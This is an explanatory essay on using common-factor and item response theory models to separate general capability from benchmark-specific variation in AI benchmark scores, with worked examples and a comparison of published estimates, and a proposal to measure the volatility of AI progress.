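# Common-factor models of AI benchmark scores and the changing volatility of AI progress

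## What the models take in and what they try to find out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, that researchers use to score AI models. Companies and independent groups have run hundreds of AI models on dozens of benchmarks, and the AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. A common-factor model is a statistical model that uses this tendency to split each score into a part from the AI model's general capability and a part specific to that AI model and that benchmark.

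The general parts, arranged by release date, form a record of progress over time. Economists use stochastic volatility models to study whether such a record has become more erratic. In these models, the typical size of the surprises is unknown and drifts randomly from one period to the next. Combining this method with the common-factor model could, in principle, settle whether AI progress now comes in bigger and less predictable jumps than it used to, which is hard to tell from charts.

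### The score matrix

Common-factor models take in a score matrix, a table with a row for each AI model, a column for each benchmark and scores as entries. Here is a small invented example, with scores in per cent.

| AI model | Release | Knowledge | Maths | Coding | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 80 | 30 | 20 | – |
| B | July 2024 | 92 | 50 | 50 | 15 |
| C | January 2025 | 88 | 40 | 30 | – |
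| D | July 2025 | – | 80 | 60 | 45 |

Three of the sixteen entries are missing. The office-work test didn't exist when model A came out, and nobody paid to run it on model C, a cheap model of little interest. By the time model D came out, the testers had dropped the knowledge test because it had reached saturation, meaning that leading models scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish between them.

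Real matrices have far more empty cells. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers 39 AI models and 14 benchmarks, with scores in 42% of the cells. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) has 1,324 scores for 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, which fill about 19% of the cells, even after excluding every AI model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The empty cells are also not randomly distributed. In Krakauer's table, the old benchmarks lack scores for late AI models, and the new benchmarks did not exist when the early AI models came out.

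The *variance* of a column is the average squared difference between its scores and their mean. The maths scores above have a mean of 50 and differ from it by −20, 0, −10 and +30, so their variance is 350. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, which here is 18.7 points. It is easier to read because it has the same unit as the scores.

*Standardisation* converts a score into the number of standard deviations it lies above or below its column's mean. Model D's 80 in maths becomes +1.60. Its 60 in coding, where the mean is 40 and the standard deviation 15.8, becomes +1.26. This matters because benchmarks use different units. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a public leaderboard that mixes percentages with an Elo rating, the kind of rating given to chess players. Without standardisation, the column with the largest numbers would dominate any average.

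*Correlation* measures how far two columns rise and fall together, from −1 (perfect opposition) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (perfect agreement). Multiplying each AI model's standardised maths score by its standardised coding score and averaging the four products gives a correlation of 0.93. Real benchmarks correlate nearly as strongly. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, using the AI models' ranks instead of their scores. Zhu, also using ranks, found an average of 0.79 among 96 configurations (AI models at a particular setting of reasoning effort) that had scores on all twelve of his benchmarks, and no pair of benchmarks correlated negatively.

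In the invented table, every column puts the AI models in the same order (A, C, B, D), so one number per model would reproduce most of the table. That number is the general factor, the single unobserved quantity that best accounts for models doing well or badly on many benchmarks at once. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 AI models on ten benchmarks.

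Model-specific variation is the part of an AI model's benchmark score that the general factor does not predict. Model B is exactly average in maths but 0.63 standard deviations above average in coding, so it codes somewhat better than its general level would suggest. Many real models also show this variation. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a one-number scale that Epoch AI fits to many benchmarks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI by 166 to 164 in September 2026, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on a version of the index for software engineering alone.

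A volatility model needs release dates to place capability estimates in time. Release dates also explain part of the correlation between benchmarks. Developers build each AI model to improve on the last, so early models score badly on everything and late ones score well, and any two benchmarks that span many years will correlate highly. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI models can complete and include results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. A benchmark with results only for models released since December 2024 could much more easily rank them differently from other benchmarks.

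The dates also define the frontier, which is the best capability reached by any model released up to a given date. In the table, models A, B and D each raise the frontier, but C does not, because it came out six months after B and scored lower. In the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scores about 150, well above most earlier models, but it is not in the frontier series because Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier, scores 153.

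### What "more erratic" can mean

Suppose that seven successive AI models score 30, 35, 40, 45, 47, 59 and 60 on a maths test. The score rises by 5 points with each model up to the fourth, then by 2, 12 and 1. Progress looks more erratic after the fourth model, and at least three different things could explain the change.

General capability may itself have started to move in jumps. Or general capability may have gone on rising smoothly while the AI models grew more specialised, so that the fifth was weak in maths for its level and the sixth strong. Or nothing about the AI models changed and the measurement got worse, perhaps because the testers cut the number of questions. (On a test of 30 questions, an AI model with an even chance on each will typically land about 9 percentage points away from its true 50%, by luck alone.)

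The maths chart cannot separate these explanations, because it is the same chart under all of them. More data can. Say that there is also a coding test, equally hard and equally responsive to general capability, and that someone runs the maths test a second time with fresh questions. The invented scores of the last three AI models might then look like this:

| What changed | Maths, first run | Coding | Maths, second run |
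|---|---|---|---|
| General capability moves in jumps | 47, 59, 60 | 47, 59, 60 | 47, 59, 60 |
| AI models are more specialised | 47, 59, 60 | 53, 51, 60 | 47, 59, 60 |
| Measurement is noisier | 47, 59, 60 | 51, 54, 61 | 52, 54, 59 |

A jump in general capability raises scores on every test. The effect of specialisation recurs when the same test is rerun, but does not carry over to the other test; here the coding scores deviate in the opposite direction, and the average of the two tests stays on the old line of 50, 55 and 60. A deviation caused by noise disappears when the test is rerun. Real data are never this clean, and all three can be present at once, but a factor model uses this logic to separate them, so it needs more than one benchmark.

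Researchers also study specialisation under the name "jaggedness". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index of it. The index is the standard deviation, across tasks, of an AI model's scores, with each score measured in standard deviations above or below the human average. Each score is capped at, say, 3 either way so that one extreme result cannot dominate. An AI model that beats people by the same margin on every task gets a 0.

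The paper's worked example has only two tasks and is meant as an illustration. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above human experts on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on visual puzzles, which gives an unevenness index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the same baselines, for an index of 0.91. The average rose by almost 0.9 while unevenness fell, so a large gain in general capability does not have to make a model's profile more uneven.

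Noise also varies widely between AI models, even on an index built from many tests. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval for each ECI score. The interval is 148.6 to 150.8 for GPT-5.1, but 140.5 to 157.8 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which was released seven weeks earlier. The frontier takes more than a year to rise by 17 points, the width of the Qwen3-Max interval. If poorly measured AI models became more common, a chart of the central estimates would look more volatile without any change in the underlying capabilities.

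### Speed and volatility

A volatility model is meant to pick out only the jumps in general capability. The speed of progress and its volatility can change independently. In the invented maths series, the first four scores rise by 5 points a step, and the last three rise by 2, 12 and 1, which also averages 5. If these were changes in general capability, progress would have become more erratic without getting faster.

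The innovation is the part of a change that the trend did not predict (the term comes from statistics and does not imply invention). With a trend of 5 points a step, the last three innovations are −3, +7 and −4, and all the earlier ones are zero. Volatility is the standard deviation of the innovations, per square root of a year. The unit has a square root because independent innovations partly cancel and their variances add up over time, so their typical total over four years is only twice as large as over one.

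Speed sets the centre of a forecast, and volatility sets its width. With a trend of 14 ECI points a year and an illustrative volatility of 3, the forecast for a year ahead is a rise of 14 points. If the innovations follow a bell curve, the actual rise will fall within about 5 points of that nine times in ten. Doubling the volatility widens the margin to about 10 points either way but leaves the forecast at 14, while doubling the speed raises the forecast to 28 and leaves the margin at about 5. Someone planning for the worst plausible case needs both numbers, and may well care more about the margin.

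The speed of AI progress has been studied more than its volatility. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (AI models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, tested how well each curve predicted later data, and found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of the four measures. This is good evidence that the centre of the forecast has moved, but it doesn't show whether progress has become more volatile around its trend.

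A recent record shows how easy it is to confuse the two. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the ECI. The previous high was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra about two months earlier. Growth of 14 points a year would account for a little over 2 points of the 5-point rise, so more than half of it is innovation. The line that Epoch AI had fitted by September, extended to the release date, gives about 168, and Fable 5.2's score is at the upper edge of the 90% interval, which runs from roughly 164 to 174.

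This could mean that progress has sped up again. It could also be an early sign that volatility has risen, or a large draw from unchanged volatility, since one result in twenty should land above a 90% interval anyway. Measurement could explain some of it too. Epoch scored Astra at 166 in September and 169 in November, and changed its method of calculation in between, though it says the change moved the scores of AI models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) rightly caution in *The Epoch Brief* that the score is "just one data point", and no method could tell these explanations apart from a single release.

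Epoch AI's interval combines the uncertainty about where the line runs with the scatter of past frontier models around it. Each fit of the line treats the scatter as equally large from beginning to end. That is a reasonable simplification with so few AI models, but it assumes that the scatter has not grown, which is the question being asked. A stochastic volatility model drops this assumption and lets the size of the scatter change over time.

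### Where the methods come from

Factor models began in psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on quite different mental tests correlated positively, and he proposed a single underlying quantity, general intelligence or *g*, to explain this. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) credits him with the idea of separating the variance that tests share from the variance particular to each, and applies it to AI by treating tasks as test items and language models as test-takers. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests on one scale. Ho and colleagues describe the method behind the ECI as similar in spirit to IRT.

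The analogy with people has limits. As Krakauer points out, psychologists sample their subjects from a natural population, whereas AI companies design each new model to beat the last, and they know the benchmarks and optimise for them.

Stochastic volatility models come from finance and macroeconomics. Share prices swing more in some months than in others, so an analyst who assumes a fixed volatility will be too confident in turbulent months and too cautious in calm ones. Macroeconomists used the same models to measure how much the swings in American output and inflation shrank after the mid-1980s.

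Combining the two traditions for AI scores is a proposal, and as of November 2026 no published work appears to have fitted a stochastic volatility model to AI benchmark results. One reason may be the shortage of data. A model of share prices can use thousands of daily observations, whereas Epoch AI counts 13 reasoning models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026.

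## Splitting scores into a general factor and specific parts

The simplest common-factor model has a single factor and is linear. It writes an AI model's standardised score on a benchmark as

x = λf + e

Each AI model has a single value of the general factor f, which applies to every benchmark. A benchmark's loading λ measures how strongly scores on it respond to the general factor, and is the same for every AI model. The specific part e is the rest of the score. If maths has a loading of 0.9, an AI model one standard deviation above average in general capability should score 0.9 standard deviations above average in maths. If it scores 1.2 instead, its specific part in maths is +0.3.

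Researchers observe only x, so they need assumptions to estimate the rest. They set the general factor's mean to 0 and its variance to 1 across AI models, which just fixes its scale. They assume that the specific parts average zero and do not correlate with the general factor. They also assume that the specific parts on different benchmarks do not correlate with each other, so among AI models of equal general capability, those that do unusually well in maths are no more likely than the others to do well in coding. This last assumption is strong, and real data often violate it.

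Together, the assumptions determine how strongly two benchmarks correlate. The correlation is the average product of the two standardised scores, and for maths and coding the product is

x₁x₂ = λ₁λ₂f² + λ₁fe₂ + λ₂fe₁ + e₁e₂

Across AI models, f² averages 1 and the last three terms average zero. That leaves λ₁λ₂, so the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings.

The same calculation for a single benchmark gives a variance of λ² plus the variance of e, and these add up to 1 because the scores are standardised. A loading of 0.9 means that 81% of the variance in maths scores comes from the general factor and 19% is specific to maths. Psychologists call these shares the *communality* and the *uniqueness*. The uniqueness includes both specialisation and noise, which we cannot separate using the factor model when each AI model takes each test only once.

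### From correlations to loadings

Suppose that, in some large set of AI models, maths correlates with coding at 0.72 and with knowledge at 0.63, while coding and knowledge correlate at 0.56. Each correlation is a product of two loadings, so multiplying the two that involve maths and dividing by the third leaves the square of the maths loading:

0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81

The maths loading is therefore 0.9. Dividing 0.72 and 0.63 by 0.9 gives loadings of 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for knowledge. The communalities are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49, which add up to 1.94. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3, and the general factor accounts for 1.94 / 3, or about 65% of it.

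Three benchmarks barely test the one-factor model, because their three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings. A fourth benchmark adds three correlations but only one loading. If office work had a loading of 0.6, it should correlate at 0.54 with maths, 0.48 with coding and 0.42 with knowledge. If the correlation with coding is instead 0.70 and the other two are as predicted, coding and office work must share something beyond general capability, perhaps the skill of operating a computer over many steps.

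Ilić and Gignac (2023) ran into this problem in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took test results from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591 of the original 3,862 AI models. All 66 correlations between their twelve tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73, compared with a typical 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests. Even so, a one-factor model fitted badly. Some tests were especially closely related, such as those on European and American history, which correlated at 0.97.

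They settled on a *bifactor model*, in which every test loads on a general factor and some tests also load on a narrower one. The narrower factor covered the knowledge and reading tests, and they also let the specific parts correlate within three pairs of tests. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the total variance. So their data support a strong general factor, but not the claim that the specific parts of the scores are all uncorrelated.

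### Factors and principal components

Many studies of benchmark scores use principal component analysis (PCA) instead of a factor model. The first principal component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across AI models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. The second is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variance of each component is its *eigenvalue*, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks.

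In the example, the three eigenvalues are 2.28, 0.45 and 0.27. The first component therefore accounts for 2.28 / 3, or about 76%, of the total variance, compared with 65% for the general factor calculated from the same three correlations.

The 11-point gap comes from the specific parts. PCA does not separate common from specific variance, and any weighted sum of scores contains some of both. Of the first component's variance of 2.28, about 1.93 is common and about 0.34 is specific. The factor model has to explain only the correlations, so it leaves out the specific variance.

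The component would also explain those correlations poorly. Its own loadings are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.83, and multiplying the last two gives a correlation of 0.73 between coding and knowledge, but the actual correlation is 0.56.

If three benchmarks were uncorrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1 and the first component would still account for a third of the variance, while a general factor would account for none of it. More generally, if all pairs among *p* benchmarks correlate equally at *r*, the general factor accounts for a share *r* of the total variance and the first component accounts for *r* + (1 − *r*)/*p*. The extra term can be large with three benchmarks, but it is less than 2 percentage points with twelve benchmarks that correlate at 0.8.

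A common way to fit a factor model to many benchmarks is *principal axis factoring*. It starts with the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between all pairs of benchmarks, which has ones on its diagonal because every benchmark correlates perfectly with itself. The method replaces these ones with guesses at the communalities, extracts components from the altered matrix, calculates new communalities from the resulting loadings, and repeats until the communalities barely change. In the example, the diagonal ends up as 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49, and the altered matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, 1.94.

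*From Benchmarks to Skills* uses this method instead of PCA because one erratic benchmark can strongly influence a principal component. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives some evidence that the choice affects prediction. Capabilities extracted with PCA predicted results on unseen benchmarks less accurately than those from a factor-style model. But the factor-style model also took the size of the AI models into account, so PCA may not explain the whole difference.

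### How many factors to keep

With enough factors, a model can reproduce almost any set of correlations, including accidental ones, so analysts need a rule for when to stop adding factors. The oldest common rule, the *Kaiser rule*, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, since a component with an eigenvalue below 1 has less variance than a single benchmark. In the three-benchmark example, it keeps one component.

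But random numbers also produce eigenvalues above 1. In a limited sample, some unrelated columns will correlate by chance, and the first component captures that correlation. *Parallel analysis* measures the size of this effect. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real one, computes the eigenvalues of each, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds a threshold, usually the 95th percentile of the corresponding eigenvalues from the random tables.

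Zhu applied parallel analysis to his 96 configurations and twelve benchmarks. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 and the second was 0.91, compared with 95th percentiles of 1.79 and 1.57 for random data. Both rules therefore give one factor here, but they would have disagreed if the second eigenvalue had been 1.3. A third rule, the Bayesian information criterion, gave four factors on the same data, because it favors even small improvements in fit when the benchmarks correlate this strongly.

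Such choices probably explain much of the disagreement over the number of AI capabilities. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used parallel analysis and kept one factor, on which all ten benchmarks loaded above 0.76. *From Benchmarks to Skills* found eight factors in the scores of 60 AI models on 44 tasks, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. It chose that number using the Kaiser rule and a requirement that the factors together explain at least 85% of the variance.

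The Kaiser rule can keep too many factors from a table of that shape. Random scores for 60 AI models on 44 tasks would typically give a largest eigenvalue above 3 and more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1. Some of the eight factors may well be real, and the paper reports that its structure is robust to changes in the tasks or AI models, but parallel analysis might keep fewer of them.

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 AI models, from GPT-3 to systems of early 2023, on 27 tasks. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which weighs a factor model's fit against its complexity. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning, and concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic".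 The three-factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards, which they attributed to the small sample.

Their factors accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance after *rotation*, so these shares don't show that the general factor was weak. When a model has several factors, many sets of loadings fit the correlations equally well. Analysts use rotation to pick a set that is easy to interpret, usually one in which each task loads mainly on one factor. This spreads the general factor's variance over all the factors. The rest of the general factor appears as correlations between the factors, which here were between 0.22 and 0.51.

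The average correlation between their 27 tasks was 0.56, so an equally weighted sum of the tasks accounts for 58% of the total variance. Before rotation, the first component accounts for at least as much variance as any other weighted sum, so it must account for at least 58%. Their data therefore contain a large general dimension as well as three interpretable groups of tasks.

### Scoring an AI model

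Once the loadings are known, we can estimate f for each AI model. Both Zhu and *From Benchmarks to Skills* use *regression scores*, the weighted sums of a model's standardised scores that minimise the expected squared error. With one factor, each benchmark's weight is proportional to its loading divided by its specific variance. A plain average of the standardised scores would be a reasonable first estimate, but it treats all benchmarks as equally informative.

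For maths this ratio is 0.9 / 0.19, or 4.74. For coding it is 0.8 / 0.36, or 2.22, and for knowledge 0.7 / 0.51, or 1.37. Each weight is the ratio divided by 8.0, which is 1 plus the sum of each ratio times its loading. This gives weights of 0.59 for maths, 0.28 for coding and 0.17 for knowledge. Maths counts more than three times as much as knowledge, although its loading is not much higher, because maths scores contain much less specific variance.

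An AI model that scores +1.0 in maths, +1.5 in coding and +0.2 in knowledge has an estimated general factor of 0.59 × 1.0 + 0.28 × 1.5 + 0.17 × 0.2, or about 1.04. Multiplying 1.04 by the loadings gives predicted scores of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.73. The AI model is close to the prediction in maths, 0.67 above it in coding and 0.53 below it in knowledge. These differences are its estimated model-specific variation.

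The estimate of 1.04 has a typical error of 0.35 standard deviations, because the variance of its error is 1 divided by the same 8.0. If only the knowledge score were available, the best estimate would be 0.7 times that score, with a typical error of 0.71. Twelve benchmarks with loadings of 0.8 would reduce the typical error to about 0.21. AI models with few scores therefore have a larger measurement error even when every test works perfectly. Their estimates also lie closer to the average, because the formula shrinks estimates more towards zero when there are fewer scores.

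PCA would weight the three benchmarks almost equally and give this AI model a score of 1.05 on the same scale. The choice between factor analysis and PCA often matters less for scores like these than for claims about how much variance is general.

### Published sizes of the general factor

The published figures range from a third to nine-tenths, but they do not measure the same quantity. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first principal component of the data behind the ECI captures about half the variance. Krakauer reports 90% for five well-known tests of knowledge, maths, coding and science. The table lists these results with those of the other studies, and its last column expresses each as the first principal component's share of total variance. Where a study does not report that share, the figure is an estimate from its average correlation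 or its loadings.

| Study | Data | Method | Published share | Share of what | As first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 on; AI models with at least 8 scores; gaps filled in | First principal component | About 50% | Total variance | About 50% |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 AI models, 27 tasks | Largest of three rotated factors | 33% | Total variance | At least 58% (estimate) |
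| Ilić and Gignac | 591 AI models, 12 tests | General factor of a bifactor model | 65.6% | Total variance | At least 75% (estimate) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 AI models, 10 benchmarks | Single factor, principal axis factoring | 75% | Total variance | About 77% (estimate) |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | First principal component | 79.4% | Total variance | 79.4% |
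| Zhu | The same | First of three factors | 74.5% | Common variance | 79.4% |
| Krakauer | 19 AI models, 5 benchmarks | First principal component | 90.0% | Total variance | 90.0% |

When the results are calculated the same way, three of the six studies fall between about 75% and 80%. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from differences in method, but the remaining gap, between 50% and 90%, must come from the data.

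### Why the figures differ

The two rows for Zhu differ because they use different denominators. The squared loadings on his three factors sum to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, or 10.45 in all. The first factor's share of this common variance is 7.79 / 10.45, or 74.5%. Its share of the total variance of the twelve benchmarks is 7.79 / 12, or 65%. A one-factor model would account for roughly 78% of the total variance if his benchmarks correlated about equally. The first factor's share is lower here because extracting three factors instead of one moved some of the general variance into the second.

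The mix of AI models probably matters more. Suppose four older models score 30 or 40 in maths and 30 or 40 in coding, in all four combinations, and four newer ones score 70 or 80 on each test, again in all four combinations. Maths and coding scores are uncorrelated within each generation, but across all eight models their correlation is 0.94.

Krakauer's 19 AI models run from Llama 2 70B Chat, which Meta released in July 2023, to reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, and their general scores rise steadily with release date. His 90% is therefore best read as the result for a sample that spans a great deal of progress. Zhu's sample has some of the same problem. When he removed the linear effect of release date, the first factor's share of common variance fell to 59.6%, although the estimate of the drop was uncertain enough to be consistent with no change.

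The choice of tests also affects the figures. Krakauer's five tests are all text-based and were standard targets for developers. Epoch AI's data include video questions, computer games and tasks using desktop software, so a general factor has to account for a wider range of abilities. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the narrow range of their tests, none of which measured spatial ability, may have inflated their general factor.

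Short tests also lower the correlations, because luck affects their scores more and counts as specific variance. Among Ilić and Gignac's six shortest tests, with roughly 30 to 50 questions each, the average correlation was 0.63 instead of 0.73. Switching a battery to shorter tests could therefore shrink the measured general factor even if the AI models had not changed.

Researchers must choose between two imperfect ways to handle missing scores. Krakauer and Zhu kept only AI models with a score on every benchmark, so Krakauer dropped 20 of his 39 AI models and Zhu dropped 325 of his 421 configurations. The remaining ones are those that testers found interesting enough to run on every benchmark. Epoch AI instead filled each gap with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar AI models.

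Such imputation can bias the result in either direction. If the neighbours are well chosen, the filled-in scores follow the general trend more closely than real scores would, and the first component looks too large. If the neighbours share only a few benchmarks with the AI model in question, the filled-in scores may be very inaccurate and weaken the correlations. This second effect may partly explain why the first component here is only 50%. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, using ranks and no imputed scores, which would suggest a first component of over 70%. However, the two analyses selected their benchmarks differently, which may also contribute to the gap.

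The way correlation is measured can change the result by 20 percentage points. When Zhu replaced his scores with ranks, the first factor's share of common variance rose from 74.5% to 94.5%. A *logit* transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, raised it to 91.8%. This is probably because benchmarks differ in difficulty. Scores on an easy benchmark climb early and then flatten out near the maximum, while scores on a hard one stay near zero and climb late. The relationship between the two sets of scores is therefore curved, even if both depend only on general capability.

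A linear factor model fits a straight line to the curved relation between capability and score, so part of the curve ends up in the specific parts or in an extra factor. Psychologists have long known of such spurious "difficulty factors" in tests that mix easy and hard questions. The problem is worse for AI benchmarks than for most human tests because AI models have moved from one end of the scale to the other within a few years. A factor model that allows for the curve can avoid this problem.

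## Fitting one capability scale when models take different tests

Besides creating spurious factors, a linear model can predict impossible scores. In data from an early edition of Epoch AI's ECI, Llama 2-7B scored 17% and Llama 2-70B scored 70% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. Their ECI scores were about 98 and 117, so a line through these points rises by 2.9 percentage points for every ECI point. For GPT-5, which has an ECI score of 150, the line predicts a GSM8K score of 165%.

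Missing scores cause another problem because the linear factor model uses standardised scores, and a standardised score depends on which other AI models took the test. In the invented table near the beginning, only models B and D took the office-work test, and they scored 15% and 45%. That column has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 15, so B's standardised score is −1.0, although B is average or better on its other three tests. B looks weak only because it is compared with D, the strongest of the four models.

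Item response theory (IRT) puts models that took different tests on one scale by estimating each test's difficulty as well as each model's capability. A low score on a hard test can therefore indicate more capability than a high score on an easy one.

### The logistic model

The usual IRT formula, which Ho and colleagues and the ECI both use, is

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

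C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. C and D are on the same scale. If they are equal, the expected score is 50%. As C rises above D the score approaches 100%, and as C falls below D it approaches 0%, so the formula never predicts an impossible score. (Guessing alone gives 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so scores on such tests need rescaling first.)

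The *logit* of a score is the natural logarithm of score / (1 − score). Applying it to both sides of the formula gives

logit(expected score) = α(C − D)

which is a straight line in C. The logistic model is therefore a one-factor model on a stretched scale, with C as the general factor and α as the loading.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, in which models write programs to solve unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On WeirdML, α(C − D) is 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.368, and σ(0.368) is 59%. On ARC-AGI, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966, and σ(0.966) is 72%.

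| Capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

(The rounded slope of 0.21 actually gives 24% at an ECI of 140. Epoch's 25% presumably comes from the unrounded slope.)

ARC-AGI separates AI models much better than WeirdML does when their capability is close to the benchmark's difficulty. Each ECI point then adds about 5 percentage points to the ARC-AGI score, compared with 2 for WeirdML. But ARC-AGI separates models well over a narrower range of capability. Between ECI 120 and 125, the expected ARC-AGI score rises only from 0.5% to 1.4%, while the WeirdML score rises from 12% to 16%.

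A benchmark's slope depends partly on how much its questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, an AI model that can solve one can solve most of them, so scores climb steeply as capability rises. Scores climb slowly when the questions range from trivial to nearly impossible.

### How shared tests link AI models

Linking puts results from different sets of tests on one scale through models or tests they share. Epoch AI's early data show how this can work for two AI models with no test in common. The table has four AI models and three maths benchmarks: GSM8K, OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems for school pupils) and FrontierMath (problems up to research level).

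| AI model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 17% | – | – | 98.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | – | 126.1 |
| o1-mini (high) | – | 47% | 1% | 136.8 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | – | 87% | 25% | 150.0 |

No column has scores for both Llama 2-7B and GPT-5. But GPT-4o mini scored far above Llama 2-7B on GSM8K, and GPT-5 scored far above GPT-4o mini on OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-4o mini's own scores, 91% on GSM8K and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, show how much harder the second test is. Adding up these gaps gives the distance from Llama 2-7B to GPT-5.

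The errors also add up. If GPT-4o mini is unusually weak at competition problems for its general level, a chain that relies on it will make OTIS Mock AIME look too hard and place everything above it too high. Real fits use many chains at once. The edition of the ECI in the table combined 1,123 results for 147 AI models on 39 benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't depend entirely on any one AI model. But the distance between two groups of AI models with few tests in common will always be uncertain, however many scores each group has.

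### The Rosetta Stone fit

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores, some from Epoch AI's own test runs, which use a consistent set-up, and the rest from outside sources, which often do not. Fitting the scale requires estimating 255 numbers, made up of 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. There are about five scores for each number to be estimated, and an average of seven per AI model.

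They find these numbers by regularised least squares. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and predicts all the scores. It then adjusts the numbers to reduce the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on the squares of the numbers themselves. Without a penalty, some of the numbers can grow without limit. If every AI model scored 0% on a benchmark, for example, raising its difficulty would always improve the fit slightly. The calculation takes a few seconds.

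The scores alone cannot determine all 255 numbers, because different sets of values can give the same predictions. The formula uses capability and difficulty only through the difference C − D, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. Halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope also changes no prediction. For the AI model at 150 on WeirdML, α(C − D) goes from 0.08 × 4.6 to 0.16 × 2.3, and both equal 0.368.

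Statisticians call this a failure of *identification* and solve it by fixing two numbers arbitrarily. Ho and colleagues set the slope of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. On the resulting scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The ECI removes the same two freedoms by setting these two AI models' scores to 130 and 150. Their gap of 0.84 on the paper's scale becomes 20 ECI points, so one unit on that scale is about 24 ECI points. GPT-4, at 1.60 on the paper's scale, should then have an ECI of about 125, and it has 125.7 in Epoch AI's early data. A small difference is expected because the two fits used somewhat different data.

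These choices do not affect the order of the AI models or the relative size of the gaps between them. The spacing does depend on the choice of the logistic curve. If we replaced every C and D with its exponential, and changed the formula to take their logarithms before applying the logistic curve, all the predicted scores would stay the same, but a steady climb in capability would look like an accelerating one.

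Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The formula guarantees only that a gain of 10 ECI points always multiplies the odds on a given benchmark by the same amount, which is about 8 for ARC-AGI. Treating equal point gains as equal gains in capability is sensible, but it is a convention, and any claim that jumps in capability are larger now than in 2023 relies on it.

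### Estimating one capability from two scores

Suppose the difficulties and slopes are known, and a new AI model scores 70% on WeirdML and 60% on ARC-AGI. The logit of 0.70 is 0.847, and dividing it by WeirdML's slope of 0.08 gives 10.6. The model should therefore be 10.6 points above WeirdML's difficulty, at an ECI of 156.0. The same method gives 147.3 for the ARC-AGI score. No single capability can match both results, so we choose the one with the smallest sum of squared errors (leaving out the penalty).

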